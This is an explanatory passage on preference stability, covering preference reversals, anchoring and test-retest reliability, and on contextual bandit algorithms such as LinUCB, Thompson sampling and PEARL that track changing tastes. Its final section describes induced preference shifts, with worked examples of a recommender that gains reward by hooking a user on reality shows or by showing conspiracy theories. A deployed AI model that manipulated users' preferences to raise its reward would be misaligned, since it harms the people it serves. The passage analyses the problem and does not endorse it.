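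If the same utility function produces both answers, they must agree. A person's lowest selling price for a bet is the amount of money they value exactly as much as the bet, so the bet they price higher has the higher utility, and they should choose it. But the students priced the long shot higher in 83% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet, and priced the safe bet higher in only 6% of the cases where they had chosen the long shot.

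Carelessness alone can't explain this. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each student has one true ranking but sometimes reports it wrongly. If p is the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, then p(1 − p) would have to be between 0.27 and 0.315 to fit the answers in their three experiments, but it can never exceed 0.25. The students weren't indifferent either, since they rated the preferences they later reversed as just as strong as the ones they kept.

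Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. This hardly affects the price of a safe bet, but it inflates the price of a long shot. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. In the first experiment, the prices of the long shots averaged $3.56 above their average payout, while those of the safe bets averaged 7 cents below theirs. When 66 other students named the most they would pay for each bet, which tends to produce lower prices, the two rates of reversal were 51% and 27%.

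In the last experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel and could revise their answers twice. The rates were still 56% and 11%. One student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, chose the safe bet all three times but finally priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400, ending up with both bets and 150 of his points. The researchers interviewed 11 students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing about this trick, and two insisted that their answers reflected how they really felt.

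In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that the psychologists' methods had caused the reversals. They varied those methods, but the reversals persisted (Collins and James, 2015). In 1996, Cox and Grether made them less common.

### Prices from a social security number

In the first experiment, 70% of the students never priced a safe bet above the long shot it was paired with, so someone who saw only the students' prices would have found an orderly preference for long shots. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) that this kind of order can rest on something arbitrary. They presented six products to 55 business students and asked whether they would buy each one for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students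 then stated the most they would pay. A random draw determined which answer counted, so a student could end up buying one of the products.

| | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless keyboard | $16 | $56 |
| Cordless trackball | $9 | $26 |
| Rare wine | $12 | $38 |
| Average wine | $9 | $28 |

Students with high numbers offered more than twice as much for an average wine as students with low numbers offered for a rare one. Yet over 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one.

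The researchers then tested an experience with no market price, listening to an unpleasant noise through headphones. Ninety students heard a sample and considered whether they would listen again for a sum taken from the first three digits of their social security number. They then said how much they would have to be paid to listen for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Those with low numbers asked for $3.55 on average and those with high numbers for $5.76, and both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer. The number had no detectable effect on where they ranked the noise in a list of nuisances that included missing a bus and having a blood test. It seems that the students' dislike of the noise was fairly settled, but the amount of money they attached to it was partly arbitrary.

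A market may not correct such prices. In another experiment, groups of six to eight students bid against each other to be paid for listening to sounds. Before bidding, some groups had considered a price of 10 cents and others a price of $1. Bids within each group moved closer together over nine rounds, but the $1 groups still earned an average of 59 cents per sound, compared with 8 cents for the 10-cent groups. Cox and Grether had likewise found that people bidding on gambles in an auction adjust their bids to the market price. Agreement with a market price therefore doesn't show that people have discovered their own preferences, because they may only have adopted other people's.

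### Preferences made when the question comes

Many psychologists conclude that people partly construct their preferences when asked about them. Ariely and colleagues suggest that a shopper has a range of acceptable prices for a wine rather than a single value. Suppose her range is $5 to $30 for an average bottle and $10 to $50 for a rare one, and someone asks whether she would pay $25 for the average bottle. Because $25 falls within her range, something irrelevant may tip her into saying yes. To be consistent with that answer, she must from then on value the average wine at $25 or more, and the rare wine at more than that.

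If this is right, the first question should matter most. To test it, the researchers played 44 students three different noises and asked after each whether they would hear it again for a certain sum. For half the students, the sum rose from 10 cents for the first noise to 50 and then 90, and for the rest it fell from 90 to 10. To hear the last noise again, students who had started at 90 cents wanted 63 cents on average, while those who had started at 10 wanted 45, even though they had just considered a price of 90. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three researchers, reports that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it.

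This limits what a consistent record of choices can show. A shopper who remembers her earlier choices and avoids contradicting them could satisfy GARP perfectly, and by Afriat's theorem a utility function would then describe her purchases correctly. But that function might have been quite different if she had seen a different first price. If a shop's software sets that first price, it helps create the preference it then measures.

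Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating these results. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes an earlier replication that found the effect for five of six products, another that found it for none of six, and a failed attempt to repeat the result with noises. In the paper's own first study, with 116 students, each extra dollar in the arbitrary number raised the average offer by 19 cents. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered between 1.3 and 1.9 times as much as those whose numbers were in the bottom fifth, compared with 2.2 to 3.5 times in 2003. Yoon and colleagues varied how they recruited people, drew the number and described the task, but none of these changes explained why earlier results had differed so much.

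The effect therefore seems real but smaller than it first appeared. Yoon and colleagues also found, by pooling several studies, that it is stronger when the arbitrary prices span more of the range that people would pay. This fits the idea that people have a range of acceptable values, and suggests that preferences are harder to influence where experience has narrowed that range.

### Taking the same test twice

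To measure stability over time, researchers give people the same test twice and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 1 if people's scores keep exactly the same relative positions and 0 if the first scores don't help predict the second. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability of three uncertainty preference measures* cites a correlation of 0.8, usually over one or two weeks, as good evidence that a measure is reliable.

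The largest collection of such evidence concerns attitudes to risk. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines 33 long-running surveys, which together include 579,114 respondents and 358 measures. Some measures are questions about how willing people are to take risks, and others are questions about how often they do risky things, such as drinking or smoking. In a third type, people choose between gambles or play a game with money at stake.

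A low correlation may mean that people changed or that the test is noisy. Bagaïni and colleagues fitted a model that separates these two causes. It estimates each measure's reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. In this model, reliability is the correlation we would expect between two tests so close together that nobody had time to change. The right-hand column below shows reliability as the chance that someone lands in the same half of the group both times, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

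| Measure | Reliability | Same half twice |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 71% |
| Reported frequency of risky behaviour | 0.60 | 70% |
| – smoking only | 0.91 | 86% |
| – ethical risks only | 0.18 | 56% |
| Choices between gambles and similar tasks | 0.25 | 58% |

Chance alone would give 50%, so a person's choices between gambles in one session do little to predict their choices in the next. The underlying attitudes seem steadier. All three types of measure showed some real change over the years but also long-term stability. The low figure for gambles therefore comes mostly from noise rather than from unusually fast changes in taste.

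It is less clear whether the measures concern the same preference. Correlations between different measures were mostly positive but small, whereas the usual minimum for two tests of the same thing is 0.5. Someone may consistently take risks with investments but avoid them with their health. A utility function with a single number for attitude to risk would then be wrong in both settings, even if each attitude were stable.

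Patience can change from day to day. Goossens and Knoef (2025), in *Time-varying risk and time preferences*, measured the preferences of 2,266 people daily during 2020, partly by having them divide money between an earlier and a later date. Patience and risk aversion both moved with the daily change in Covid hospital admissions, although comparisons of averages between survey waves suggested stability. According to an earlier version of the study, *COVID‐19 Crisis*, an increase of two standard deviations in that change lowered the average annual discount rate from 4.3% to 2.6%, which raises the present value of 100 euros due in a year from 95.9 to 97.5 euros. The difference is small, and the other experimental methods in the study didn't detect it.

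### Predicting people from their own earlier choices

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *DRACULA*, tested stability in a setting closer to everyday use of AI. Nineteen computer scientists asked questions of an AI research assistant, a program that reads scientific papers and writes a report. Before each report, the program suggested up to eight things it could do, such as adding a section on datasets, and the scientists ticked the ones they wanted. Five months later, 18 of them each returned to four of their questions and made the choices again.

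The researchers measured how well the second set of ticks predicted the first, using a score called F1. For ticked suggestions, it combines precision (the share of predicted ticks that were real) with recall (the share of real ticks that were predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score for rejected suggestions works the same way, and the researchers averaged the two. If someone ticks 68 out of 100 suggestions on both occasions, and 54 of those ticks are on the same suggestions, the F1 for ticks is 54/68, or 0.79. They reject 32 each time, including 18 that they reject both times, so the F1 for rejections is 18/32, or 0.56. The average is 0.68, though they changed their mind about 28 of the 100 suggestions. Random guessing scores about 0.5.

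The choices the scientists made the second time predicted their first choices with an F1 of 0.672. OpenAI's GPT-5, given each person's earlier choices on other questions, did about as well, scoring 0.664 on the same suggestions.

The figure of 0.672 is not an upper limit on what a model could achieve. Suppose Nora's tastes never change and she picks a comedy with probability 0.7 every evening. Her choices on any two evenings match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that always predicts a comedy is right 70% of the time. A single repeated choice is noisy, but a model can average out the noise over a long history. The repeat also came five months later, whereas GPT-5 worked from choices made within the original five weeks.

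Consistency also varied widely between people, from 0.434 for one scientist to 0.945 for another, although these figures are rough because they are based on only about 32 suggestions per person. GPT-5 did better than the scientists' own second choices for some of the least consistent people and much worse for some of the most consistent, so a better model could still find stable preferences that GPT-5 missed.

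The scientists had reasons for many of the changes. One had asked for a definition of fall detection because it suited the intended audience, then rejected it five months later because "they already know what a fall is". Another had become interested in solutions instead of new insights. Their goals had changed, and neither goal was in the record. Balepur and colleagues also had the scientists write down five rules describing their ideal assistant. GPT-5 predicted choices less well from these rules (0.603) than from past choices (0.683). People's descriptions of their own attitudes to risk are more stable than their behaviour in experiments, but a stable answer to a general question may not help much to predict a particular choice.

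### The case for fixed tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that we can treat tastes as fixed, and even as the same for everyone. They attributed apparent changes in taste to changes in prices, income, knowledge and accumulated experience. On their account, someone who listens to a lot of classical music learns to appreciate it, so she enjoys each further hour more and her demand for music grows, even though her underlying tastes haven't changed.

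Suppose a comedy is always worth 2 to Nora, while a documentary is worth 1 + 0.25n, where n is the number of documentaries she has already seen. At first she picks comedies. If a friend takes her to five documentaries, the next one is worth 2.25 and she starts picking them herself. The same utility function explains both periods, though an observer who ignored n would conclude that her taste had changed.

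This approach has advantages. The formula predicts that a viewer who has seen no documentaries won't switch, whereas "her taste changed" can explain any choice after the fact and predicts nothing. It also provides a single standard for comparing how well off Nora was before and after. The claim that everyone shares the same tastes has less support. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic lockdown affect risk attitudes?* cites work by Dasgupta and colleagues, who found that, after allowing for people's circumstances, attitudes to risk were stable over time but differed from person to person.

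The weakness is that nothing limits what can count as experience. If the utility function may depend on everything that has happened to Nora so far, she never faces the same situation twice, so no two of her choices can contradict each other. Some function will always fit, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair. The two sides can even disagree only about labels. In their smoking study, Adams and colleagues called the changing number α "taste", but Stigler and Becker could call it "knowledge of the risks", and the purchases would fit equally well.

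The theory becomes testable once someone decides in advance which circumstances matter and how. If only n matters and each documentary makes the next one better, then Nora won't go back to comedies after switching to documentaries, as long as both are available. If she does, that version of the theory is false.

Preference reversals are harder to reconcile with a fixed utility function than slow changes are. Only an hour passed between the students' choices and the prices they gave, and the bets stayed the same. The function could stay fixed if the form of the question were one of its inputs, but each bet would then have one utility for choosing and another for pricing, and an assistant would have no way of knowing which to act on.

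### Which preferences hold still long enough

A preference must last long enough for an observer to collect the evidence needed to fit it. If one test has reliability r, the average of n repeats has reliability nr/(1 + (n − 1)r), provided that the errors are independent and the preference doesn't change. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes twelve repeats when r is 0.25, the figure for gambles, and three when r is 0.6. Twelve monthly sessions would take a year, and the preference may have changed by then, so it is better to ask many questions over a few weeks and refit later.

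Established habits such as smoking appear stable enough that a model of them can be fitted from few observations and used for a year or more, with occasional updates. General willingness to take risks is stable enough over similar periods to compare groups, but a single answer is weak evidence of how willing a particular person is to take risks. Estimating patience requires measurements from several days, so that one day's news doesn't distort the result.

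Rankings of similar, familiar goods are more trustworthy than the sums of money people attach to those goods. But Ariely and colleagues observed the rankings in a single session, so their results don't show how long the rankings last. An estimate of what someone would pay for an unfamiliar experience may change if the question is worded differently, even on the same afternoon.

What people want from a piece of work depends on what it is for. A few weeks of past choices help predict what a user wants, but they can't show whether today's report on fall detection is for her or for her audience, so the assistant would do better to ask.

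## How do contextual bandits learn a person's tastes, and how do they follow changes?

A streaming service that sees Nora every evening can use a contextual bandit to learn her tastes. The bandit revises its estimate after each choice she makes, and it can show her a film partly to find out whether she likes it. The name compares the options to slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", whose payouts a player can learn only by pulling the lever.

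### Context, choice and feedback

A bandit repeats three steps. It receives the context, which is the information the system has about the person, the options and the moment. It picks an option. Then it receives the reward for that option and updates its estimates. The reward is usually 1 if the person clicks or presses play and 0 otherwise, so a film's expected reward is the probability that the person plays it. That probability is only a rough guide to whether the person wants it.

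The algorithm gets feedback only on the option it shows. Suppose the service shows Nora a documentary on the first evening, when she is tired, and she skips it. The next evening it shows her a comedy and she plays it. If the service always showed the kind of film with the highest success rate so far, it would show her only comedies from then on. The record for documentaries would stay at zero plays from one showing, even if she would have enjoyed most of them.

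A bandit therefore has to explore by sometimes showing an option that looks worse than the best one. The simplest way is to show a random film on, say, one evening in ten. But this wastes some evenings on films the service already has good evidence she dislikes. Exploring the options the service knows least about is more efficient.

### LinUCB

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* introduced LinUCB, which does this and which companies still use. LinUCB describes each option by a list of d numbers, x, and assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them:

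expected reward = θ·x

The algorithm has to learn the weights θ, which represent the person's tastes. It stores a d × d matrix A, which records how often it has tried each combination of features, and a vector b, which is the sum of the features of the options that earned a reward. A starts as the identity matrix I and b starts at zero. Each round goes as follows.

1. Estimate the weights as θ̂ = A⁻¹b.
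2. Give each available option the score θ̂·x + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x), and show the option with the highest score.
3. Observe the reward r, then add xxᵀ to A and r·x to b.

The first part of the score is the predicted reward. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large when the algorithm has rarely tried anything like x. The number α sets how much the bonus counts. The two parts add up to an optimistic but plausible value for the option, called an upper confidence bound (the "UCB" in the name).

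Suppose comedies are (1, 0), documentaries are (0, 1), and α is 1. At first both kinds of film have an estimate of 0 and a bonus of 1. The service breaks the tie by showing Nora a comedy, and she plays it. The top-left entry of A rises from 1 to 2, and b becomes (1, 0), so θ̂ is (0.5, 0). The bonus for comedies falls to √(1/2), or about 0.71.

| | Estimate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
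| Documentary (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of each (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

The estimate is 0.5 rather than 1 because starting A at I pulls early estimates towards zero. The last row shows that evidence carries over to films the service has never tried, since the rewards from comedies also raise the estimate for a comic documentary.

The service shows a comedy again the next evening. If Nora skips it, the estimate for comedies falls to 0.33 and the bonus to 0.58, for a score of 0.91. Documentaries still score 1, so the service shows her one on the third evening.

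The amount of exploration depends on α. For the true expected reward to lie within the bonus of the estimate with probability 1 − δ, the 2010 paper sets

α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2)

For 95% confidence, this gives an α of about 2.36. With that value, the service would have shown a documentary on the second evening, because the bonus would have outweighed the comedy's one success. The paper notes that the formula may lead to more exploration than is useful, and suggests tuning α to earn more clicks.

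### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling explores through randomness instead of adding a bonus. It keeps a probability distribution over each option's expected reward. Each round, it draws one value from each distribution and shows the option with the highest draw.

When the reward is 1 or 0, the usual choice is a Beta distribution, which needs only two counts. After s plays and f skips, the distribution is Beta(s + 1, f + 1). Suppose the service has shown Nora ten comedies, of which she played seven, and no documentaries. Comedies then have Beta(8, 4), with an average of 0.67. Documentaries have Beta(1, 1), in which every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The draw for documentaries is higher a third of the time, so the service shows her one a third of the time. If Nora skips the first documentary, the chance of another the next evening drops to 13%. If she plays it, the chance rises to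 54%.

*A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Loh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) extends these counts to options the system has never shown. A click on one item counts as a fraction of a click on a similar item, and the fraction grows with the similarity. On records from Microsoft News, the method got 12.4% more clicks than the other algorithms they tried.

### Learning from comparisons

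A bandit that learns from clicks scores each option separately, as 1 if the person clicks and 0 if not. A duelling bandit instead shows two options and learns which the person prefers. This suits chatbots, because users can easily say which of two answers is better but may find it hard to score either one.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) applies this to a maths tutor that can answer in six styles, such as a rigorous proof, a worked example or a series of guiding questions. Each student asks 24 questions. For each question, the system picks two styles and shows an answer in each, and the student chooses one. The system models the student's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, using a utility that is linear in the features of the style and the question, as in LinUCB.

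Since the student has to read both answers, both count towards the regret:

regret = 2 × U(best) − U(first shown) − U(second shown)

If the best style is worth 1 to a student and the system shows two styles worth 0.9 and 0.6, the regret is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. If the style worth 0.9 is the second best, 0.1 of that regret is unavoidable, because even a perfect system has to show two different styles. The remaining 0.4 is the excess regret.

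Their algorithm starts each new student from the patterns of taste it found in earlier students, then adjusts to the student's own choices. On three groups of students not used in development, it removed 44% to 48% of the excess regret from showing random pairs. This was a little over half of what a linear model could achieve if it had each student's best-fitting weights from the start.

The students were simulated by a language model, GPT-6 Luna, which read a description of each student and chose between the answers for the student. Two of the researchers also judged 204 of the comparisons. The language model agreed with one 74% of the time and the other 73%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 70% of the time. But the researchers were also guessing what an imaginary student would like. The results therefore show that the algorithm can learn the tastes a language model attributes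 to a student, and a trial with real students could turn out differently.

### From Yahoo to Target

Testing a bandit on old records is difficult because the records don't show how people would have responded to options they never saw. In 2010, the Yahoo researchers avoided this problem by using records from May 2009, when the company had shown randomly chosen articles to some visitors. They went through the visits one at a time and had the algorithm choose an article for each. If it chose the article the visitor had actually seen, they counted the result and let the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise, they skipped the visit.

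With 20 articles to choose from, this method would use only about one visit in 20, but it gives an unbiased estimate of how the algorithm would have performed. Over 33 million recorded visits, LinUCB earned 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored who the visitor was, and its advantage was greater when there was less data. The method assumes that visits are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so it can't show how an algorithm performs when earlier recommendations change what people want.

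Companies now test bandits on live traffic. Target's trial ran for almost two weeks and raised clicks on the website by 4.9%. Rath and colleagues estimate that the bandit's regret levelled off after three days, as it settled on rows such as "Users also Viewed". However, most visitors to these pages weren't logged in. Of the 24 features the bandit used, 18 describe the product on the page and six describe what the visitor has recently viewed, bought or put in a cart. The bandit therefore mostly learns what people looking at a sofa, for example, tend to click, rather than any one person's tastes.

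*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) suggests that such gains may involve no personalisation. It reports on push notifications at a large online marketplace, which chose between about five versions of a message. Only a policy that used information about the recipient did better than choosing a message at random, but the estimated benefit of sending different people different messages was close to zero. In a later test, the company used LinUCB but still chose at random 10% of the time, which provides unbiased data for comparing other policies.

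Dream11, an Indian fantasy-sports platform, uses a bandit to set how many teams can enter its contests. Agrawal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization*, report that the bandit raised revenue by 0.42% in a trial with 6 million users, and by 0.51% after it became the default in May 2025. They say ordinary contextual bandits struggle on the platform because a user's behaviour can change suddenly after a discount or a big win. Their system arranges users and matches in a tree. When it lacks clear evidence about a narrow group of users, it uses what works for the broader group.

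### Where a bandit assumes stable tastes

LinUCB has a guaranteed limit on its regret. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (Das, Radji and colleagues, 2026) lists several algorithms of this type whose total regret over T rounds is at most about d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Quadrupling the number of rounds only doubles this limit, so the limit on average regret per round halves. With enough rounds, the algorithm does almost as well per round as one that knew the person's tastes from the start.

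The proofs assume that θ is the same in every round. Das and colleagues allow the context to drift, but they also keep each person's preferences fixed. A bandit that takes the hour and the device as inputs, like Spotify's, can handle tastes that vary with them, but those inputs don't help it handle a change in θ itself.

The trouble is that updates only add to the matrix A, so an option's bonus can only shrink. Suppose the service has shown Nora 99 comedies, of which she played 69, and 15 documentaries, of which she played three. With α at 1, comedies score 0.69 + 0.10 = 0.79 and documentaries 0.19 + 0.25 = 0.44.

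Now her tastes change, and she would play every documentary but only 30% of comedies. The service keeps showing comedies, and its estimate for them falls slowly because the old successes still count. It would show another 336 comedies, which takes about 11 months at one an evening, before their score dropped below 0.44 and it tried a documentary.

### Do people enjoy the same thing equally each time?

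In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023) directly tested the assumption that tastes are fixed. They recruited 360 online workers, who each read 50 comics in less than half an hour and rated their enjoyment of each one from 1 to 9. The analysis covers the 316 who passed attention checks. The comics came from five series, and people in the two groups relevant here read ten from each.

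Those two groups read the same 50 comics in different orders. Forty people cycled through the five series, reading one comic from each in turn. Another 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. If people's enjoyment of a series doesn't depend on what they have just read, the two groups should give it about the same average rating. The table shows the cycling group's average rating minus the other group's.

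| Series | All readers | Daily comic readers | Less frequent readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.29 | −0.39 | 0.78 |
| Gags | 0.13 | −0.56 | 0.64 |
| Office | 0.05 | −0.65 | 0.55 |
| Conservative politics | 0.45 | −0.69 | 1.27 |
| Liberal politics | 0.57 | −0.66 | 1.48 |

Overall, people rated the family comics and both kinds of political cartoon significantly higher when the comics were cycled. People who rarely read comics preferred variety in every series. Daily readers instead gave higher ratings when they read ten of the same kind in a row.

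The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two orders went to different people, who vary a lot in how generously they rate. People's totals for the 50 comics ranged from about 200 to over 400. Only 17 daily readers were in the group that cycled between series and 16 in the group that did not, so a few generous raters in one group could produce a difference of about 0.6 in all five series at once. Leqi and colleagues also calculated their confidence intervals by resampling ratings separately at each position in the sequence. This method ignores that each person gave ten ratings per series, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Few people read 50 comics in one sitting, so boredom may also have affected the results.

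The order plausibly still matters, and a bandit chooses it. Order can have an effect even when tastes stay the same. Someone who always enjoys the first cartoon more than the tenth has a stable taste for variety, but a model with one fixed number per series can't represent it.

### Forgetting old evidence

The simplest way to follow changing tastes is to use only recent evidence. With a sliding window, the system ignores anything older than a set number of days or interactions. Rath and colleagues do this with Target's bandit, retraining it every day on the most recent days of data.

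Discounting is a smoother alternative. Russac, Vernade and Cappé (2019), in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments*, adapted LinUCB so that each observation loses a fixed proportion of its weight every round. For Nora's original ten evenings, a discount of 0.8 per evening gives the latest choice a weight of 1, the one before it 0.8, the one before that 0.64, and so on. The ten weights add up to 4.46.

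If the seven comedies came last, their weights add up to 3.95, and the weighted share of comedies is 0.89. If the three documentaries came last, the comedies' weights add up to only 2.02, and the share is 0.45. The unweighted share is 0.70 in both cases, so discounting is what makes the share depend on the order of her choices.

It also restarts exploration. After ten evenings without a documentary, the 15 in the earlier example would count as only 1.6. The bonus for documentaries would grow from 0.25 to 0.62, so the service would try another before 11 months had passed.

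The drawback is that the estimate never settles. The table shows what happens when Nora's taste for comedies stays at 70% and the service has a long record of her choices.

| Discount per evening | As precise as this many equally weighted evenings | Standard error of the 70% | Evenings after a change until new choices outweigh old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 | 0.15 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 0.07 | 14 |
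| 0.98 | 99 | 0.05 | 35 |

With a discount of 0.8, a few documentaries in a row can shift the service's estimate as if Nora's tastes had changed when they haven't, and the service keeps using evenings to explore even though it soon discounts the results. With 0.98, the estimate is fairly precise, but for a month after a real change the service mostly chooses programmes to suit her old tastes. The best discount depends on how often her tastes change, and the service doesn't have that information in advance.

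Loh and colleagues reduce this problem by using evidence from similar items. Demand for skis and snowboards rises and falls together over the year, so a shop can learn something about snowboard demand from a few recent ski sales, even if its recent data contain no snowboards. This works as long as the two products stay similar while their popularity changes.

### Detecting a change

Another approach is to keep all the evidence until something seems to have changed, then start again. The algorithm might compare the average reward in a recent window with the average before it, and reset its estimates if the gap is too large to be chance. Between changes it learns as fast as an ordinary bandit. However, it has to make enough bad recommendations to detect each change, and it may miss a small or gradual one.

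Regular patterns are a particular problem for change detectors. Shen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations*, point out that many tastes vary with the time of day and week. In check-in records from New York, people go to offices and coffee shops on weekday mornings, and to gyms and churches on weekend mornings. A change detector could reset itself every Saturday and Monday, each time discarding what it had learned about the other part of the week.

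Shen and colleagues instead divide the week into 35 periods, five for each day, and train a neural network to produce separate preference weights for each period. The system therefore already has weights for the next Saturday morning. This method treats tastes as stable but dependent on the setting, so it wouldn't help with a lasting change, such as someone giving up going to the gym.

### Modelling satiation

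When people tire of something because they have just had it, the older evidence about their tastes is still correct, so the system should not forget it. Leqi and colleagues describe several kinds of bandit that model this effect directly. In "rotting" bandits, an option loses value the more often the system shows it. In "recharging" bandits, its value depends on how long ago the system last showed it, so it can recover. In "rebounding" bandits, from Leqi and colleagues' earlier work, the system has to learn how fast each person tires of something and recovers.

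Suppose a comedy is worth 1 to Nora if she watched a documentary the evening before, but only 0.4 if she watched another comedy. A documentary is always worth 0.6 to her. Showing her a comedy every evening earns 0.4 per evening after the first, showing a documentary every evening earns 0.6, and alternating earns 0.8 on average.

Regret usually compares an algorithm with the best single option, which here is documentaries, so a service that showed Nora only documentaries would have no regret, even though she could have been a third better off. Leqi and colleagues therefore recommend comparing algorithms with a policy that can adapt to what the person has just seen. An ordinary contextual bandit could find the better pattern if last night's film were part of the context. With slower effects, such as tiring of comedies over a month, the system would have to plan ahead, because today's choice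 affects the value of many later ones. The system can then also influence what people come to want, which is a separate problem.

### PEARL

Sliding windows and discounts forget everything at the same rate, but people rarely change all their tastes at once. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot user who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones, but has always wanted them to be accurate. A discount would make the system relearn the preference for accuracy as well. The paper's bandit becomes less certain only where its predictions turn out to be wrong.

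The algorithm uses a small neural network to turn the user and each possible answer into a list of 128 features, and keeps a matrix A for those features, as LinUCB does. It also tracks its average recent prediction error for each user and multiplies the exploration bonus by that error, so it explores little with users it predicts well.

After each rating, PEARL makes the usual update, which reduces uncertainty. If the error was larger than that user's recent average, and the average itself isn't tiny, PEARL then adds some uncertainty back:

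A⁻¹ ← A⁻¹ + η × error² × ggᵀ

Here g is the feature list of the answer it showed, and η is a small constant, normally 0.01. A cap stops the uncertainty from rising above its starting level. In the film example, suppose the service has shown Nora so many comedies that their entry in A⁻¹ is 0.01, which gives a bonus of 0.10 before scaling. One error of 0.8 adds 0.0064 to that entry and raises the bonus to about 0.13. The bonus for documentaries stays the same. If the errors continue, the bonus for comedies keeps growing until the cap stops it. It shrinks again once the predictions improve.

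To test this, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. They kept 5,011 cases where someone had rated four answers to the same prompt and the ratings differed clearly. The bandit picked one of the four answers and received only that answer's rating. PRISM contains no record of people changing their minds, so the researchers simulated it. After training the model on half of each person's data, they reversed some people's ratings, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. These are the average rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, when half of the people had their ratings reversed.

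| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| Sliding window (best of three lengths) | 0.560 |
| Discount of 0.99 per interaction | 0.581 |
| Learning without exploration | 0.601 |
| Fixed amount of exploration | 0.610 |
| Discount of 0.999 per interaction | 0.614 |
| PEARL without restoring uncertainty | 0.616 |
| Restarting when errors are high | 0.621 |
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Always picking the best answer | 0.875 |

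PEARL scored 0.040 higher than a model that learned without exploring, and 0.025 higher than a version of PEARL that never restores uncertainty. When nobody's tastes changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and the model that learned without exploring scored 0.684, a difference small enough to be chance. Continuing to learn in some way mattered most. When three quarters of the people changed tastes, a model that had stopped learning scored 0.480, which was worse than choosing at random.

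The comparison puts the older methods at somewhat of a disadvantage. All 1,500 people share one matrix, and the longest sliding window held 1,000 interactions, fewer than one per person. A discount of 0.99 per interaction reduces the influence of old data even faster. Separate windows or discounts for each person might have done better. The comparison also included only two discounts, one too strong and the other almost too weak to matter.

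Restoring uncertainty also helped much less when the change was milder. It added only 0.2 points when a quarter of the people changed, and the same when three quarters of them changed gradually and then settled. Reversing all of someone's ratings is also a strange test for a method designed for people who change some tastes and keep others.

The people in the test had only about three interactions each, so the researchers ran through the same data ten times, and the scores above come from the tenth pass. On the first pass, when half of the people had changed, PEARL was 0.4 points ahead of learning without exploration, which could be chance. When a quarter had changed, it was 1.3 points behind. Someone who uses a chatbot occasionally may change their mind again before PEARL has adapted.

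## What happens when the system changes the preferences it is learning?

The methods for following changing tastes assume that the changes come from outside the system. If Nora loses interest in comedies because she has changed jobs, the service only has to notice and adapt. But the system's own actions can also change her tastes, which is called an induced preference shift. A system rewarded for satisfying Nora's future tastes can earn more reward by shifting them towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

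Suppose Nora plays 60% of the comedies the service shows her and 30% of the reality shows. After ten evenings of being offered reality shows, she would be hooked and play 90% of them. Over N evenings, offering comedies earns 0.6N plays on average, while offering reality shows earns

0.3 × 10 + 0.9 × (N − 10) = 0.9N − 6

The second number is larger when N is above 20, so a system that plans a month ahead will hook her. A better method of tracking her tastes would only help the service detect sooner that she was hooked, not prevent it.

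### When the reward function can change

To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues, whose Alice and Bob appeared near the start, extend the Markov decision process. In place of a single reward function, their dynamic reward Markov decision process has a whole family of them, written R_θ. The label θ stands for the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they rate what happens. The system's action a can change θ as well as the outside state s, with probabilities

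T(s', θ' | s, θ, a)

The same action can therefore have different rewards depending on the person's state of mind. If no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, someone must decide which of those functions count before any policy can be called best.

Each round, Bob's system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state.

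| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reward by Bob's original standards | −100 | 10 |
| Reward by his standards as a believer | 100 | −100 |

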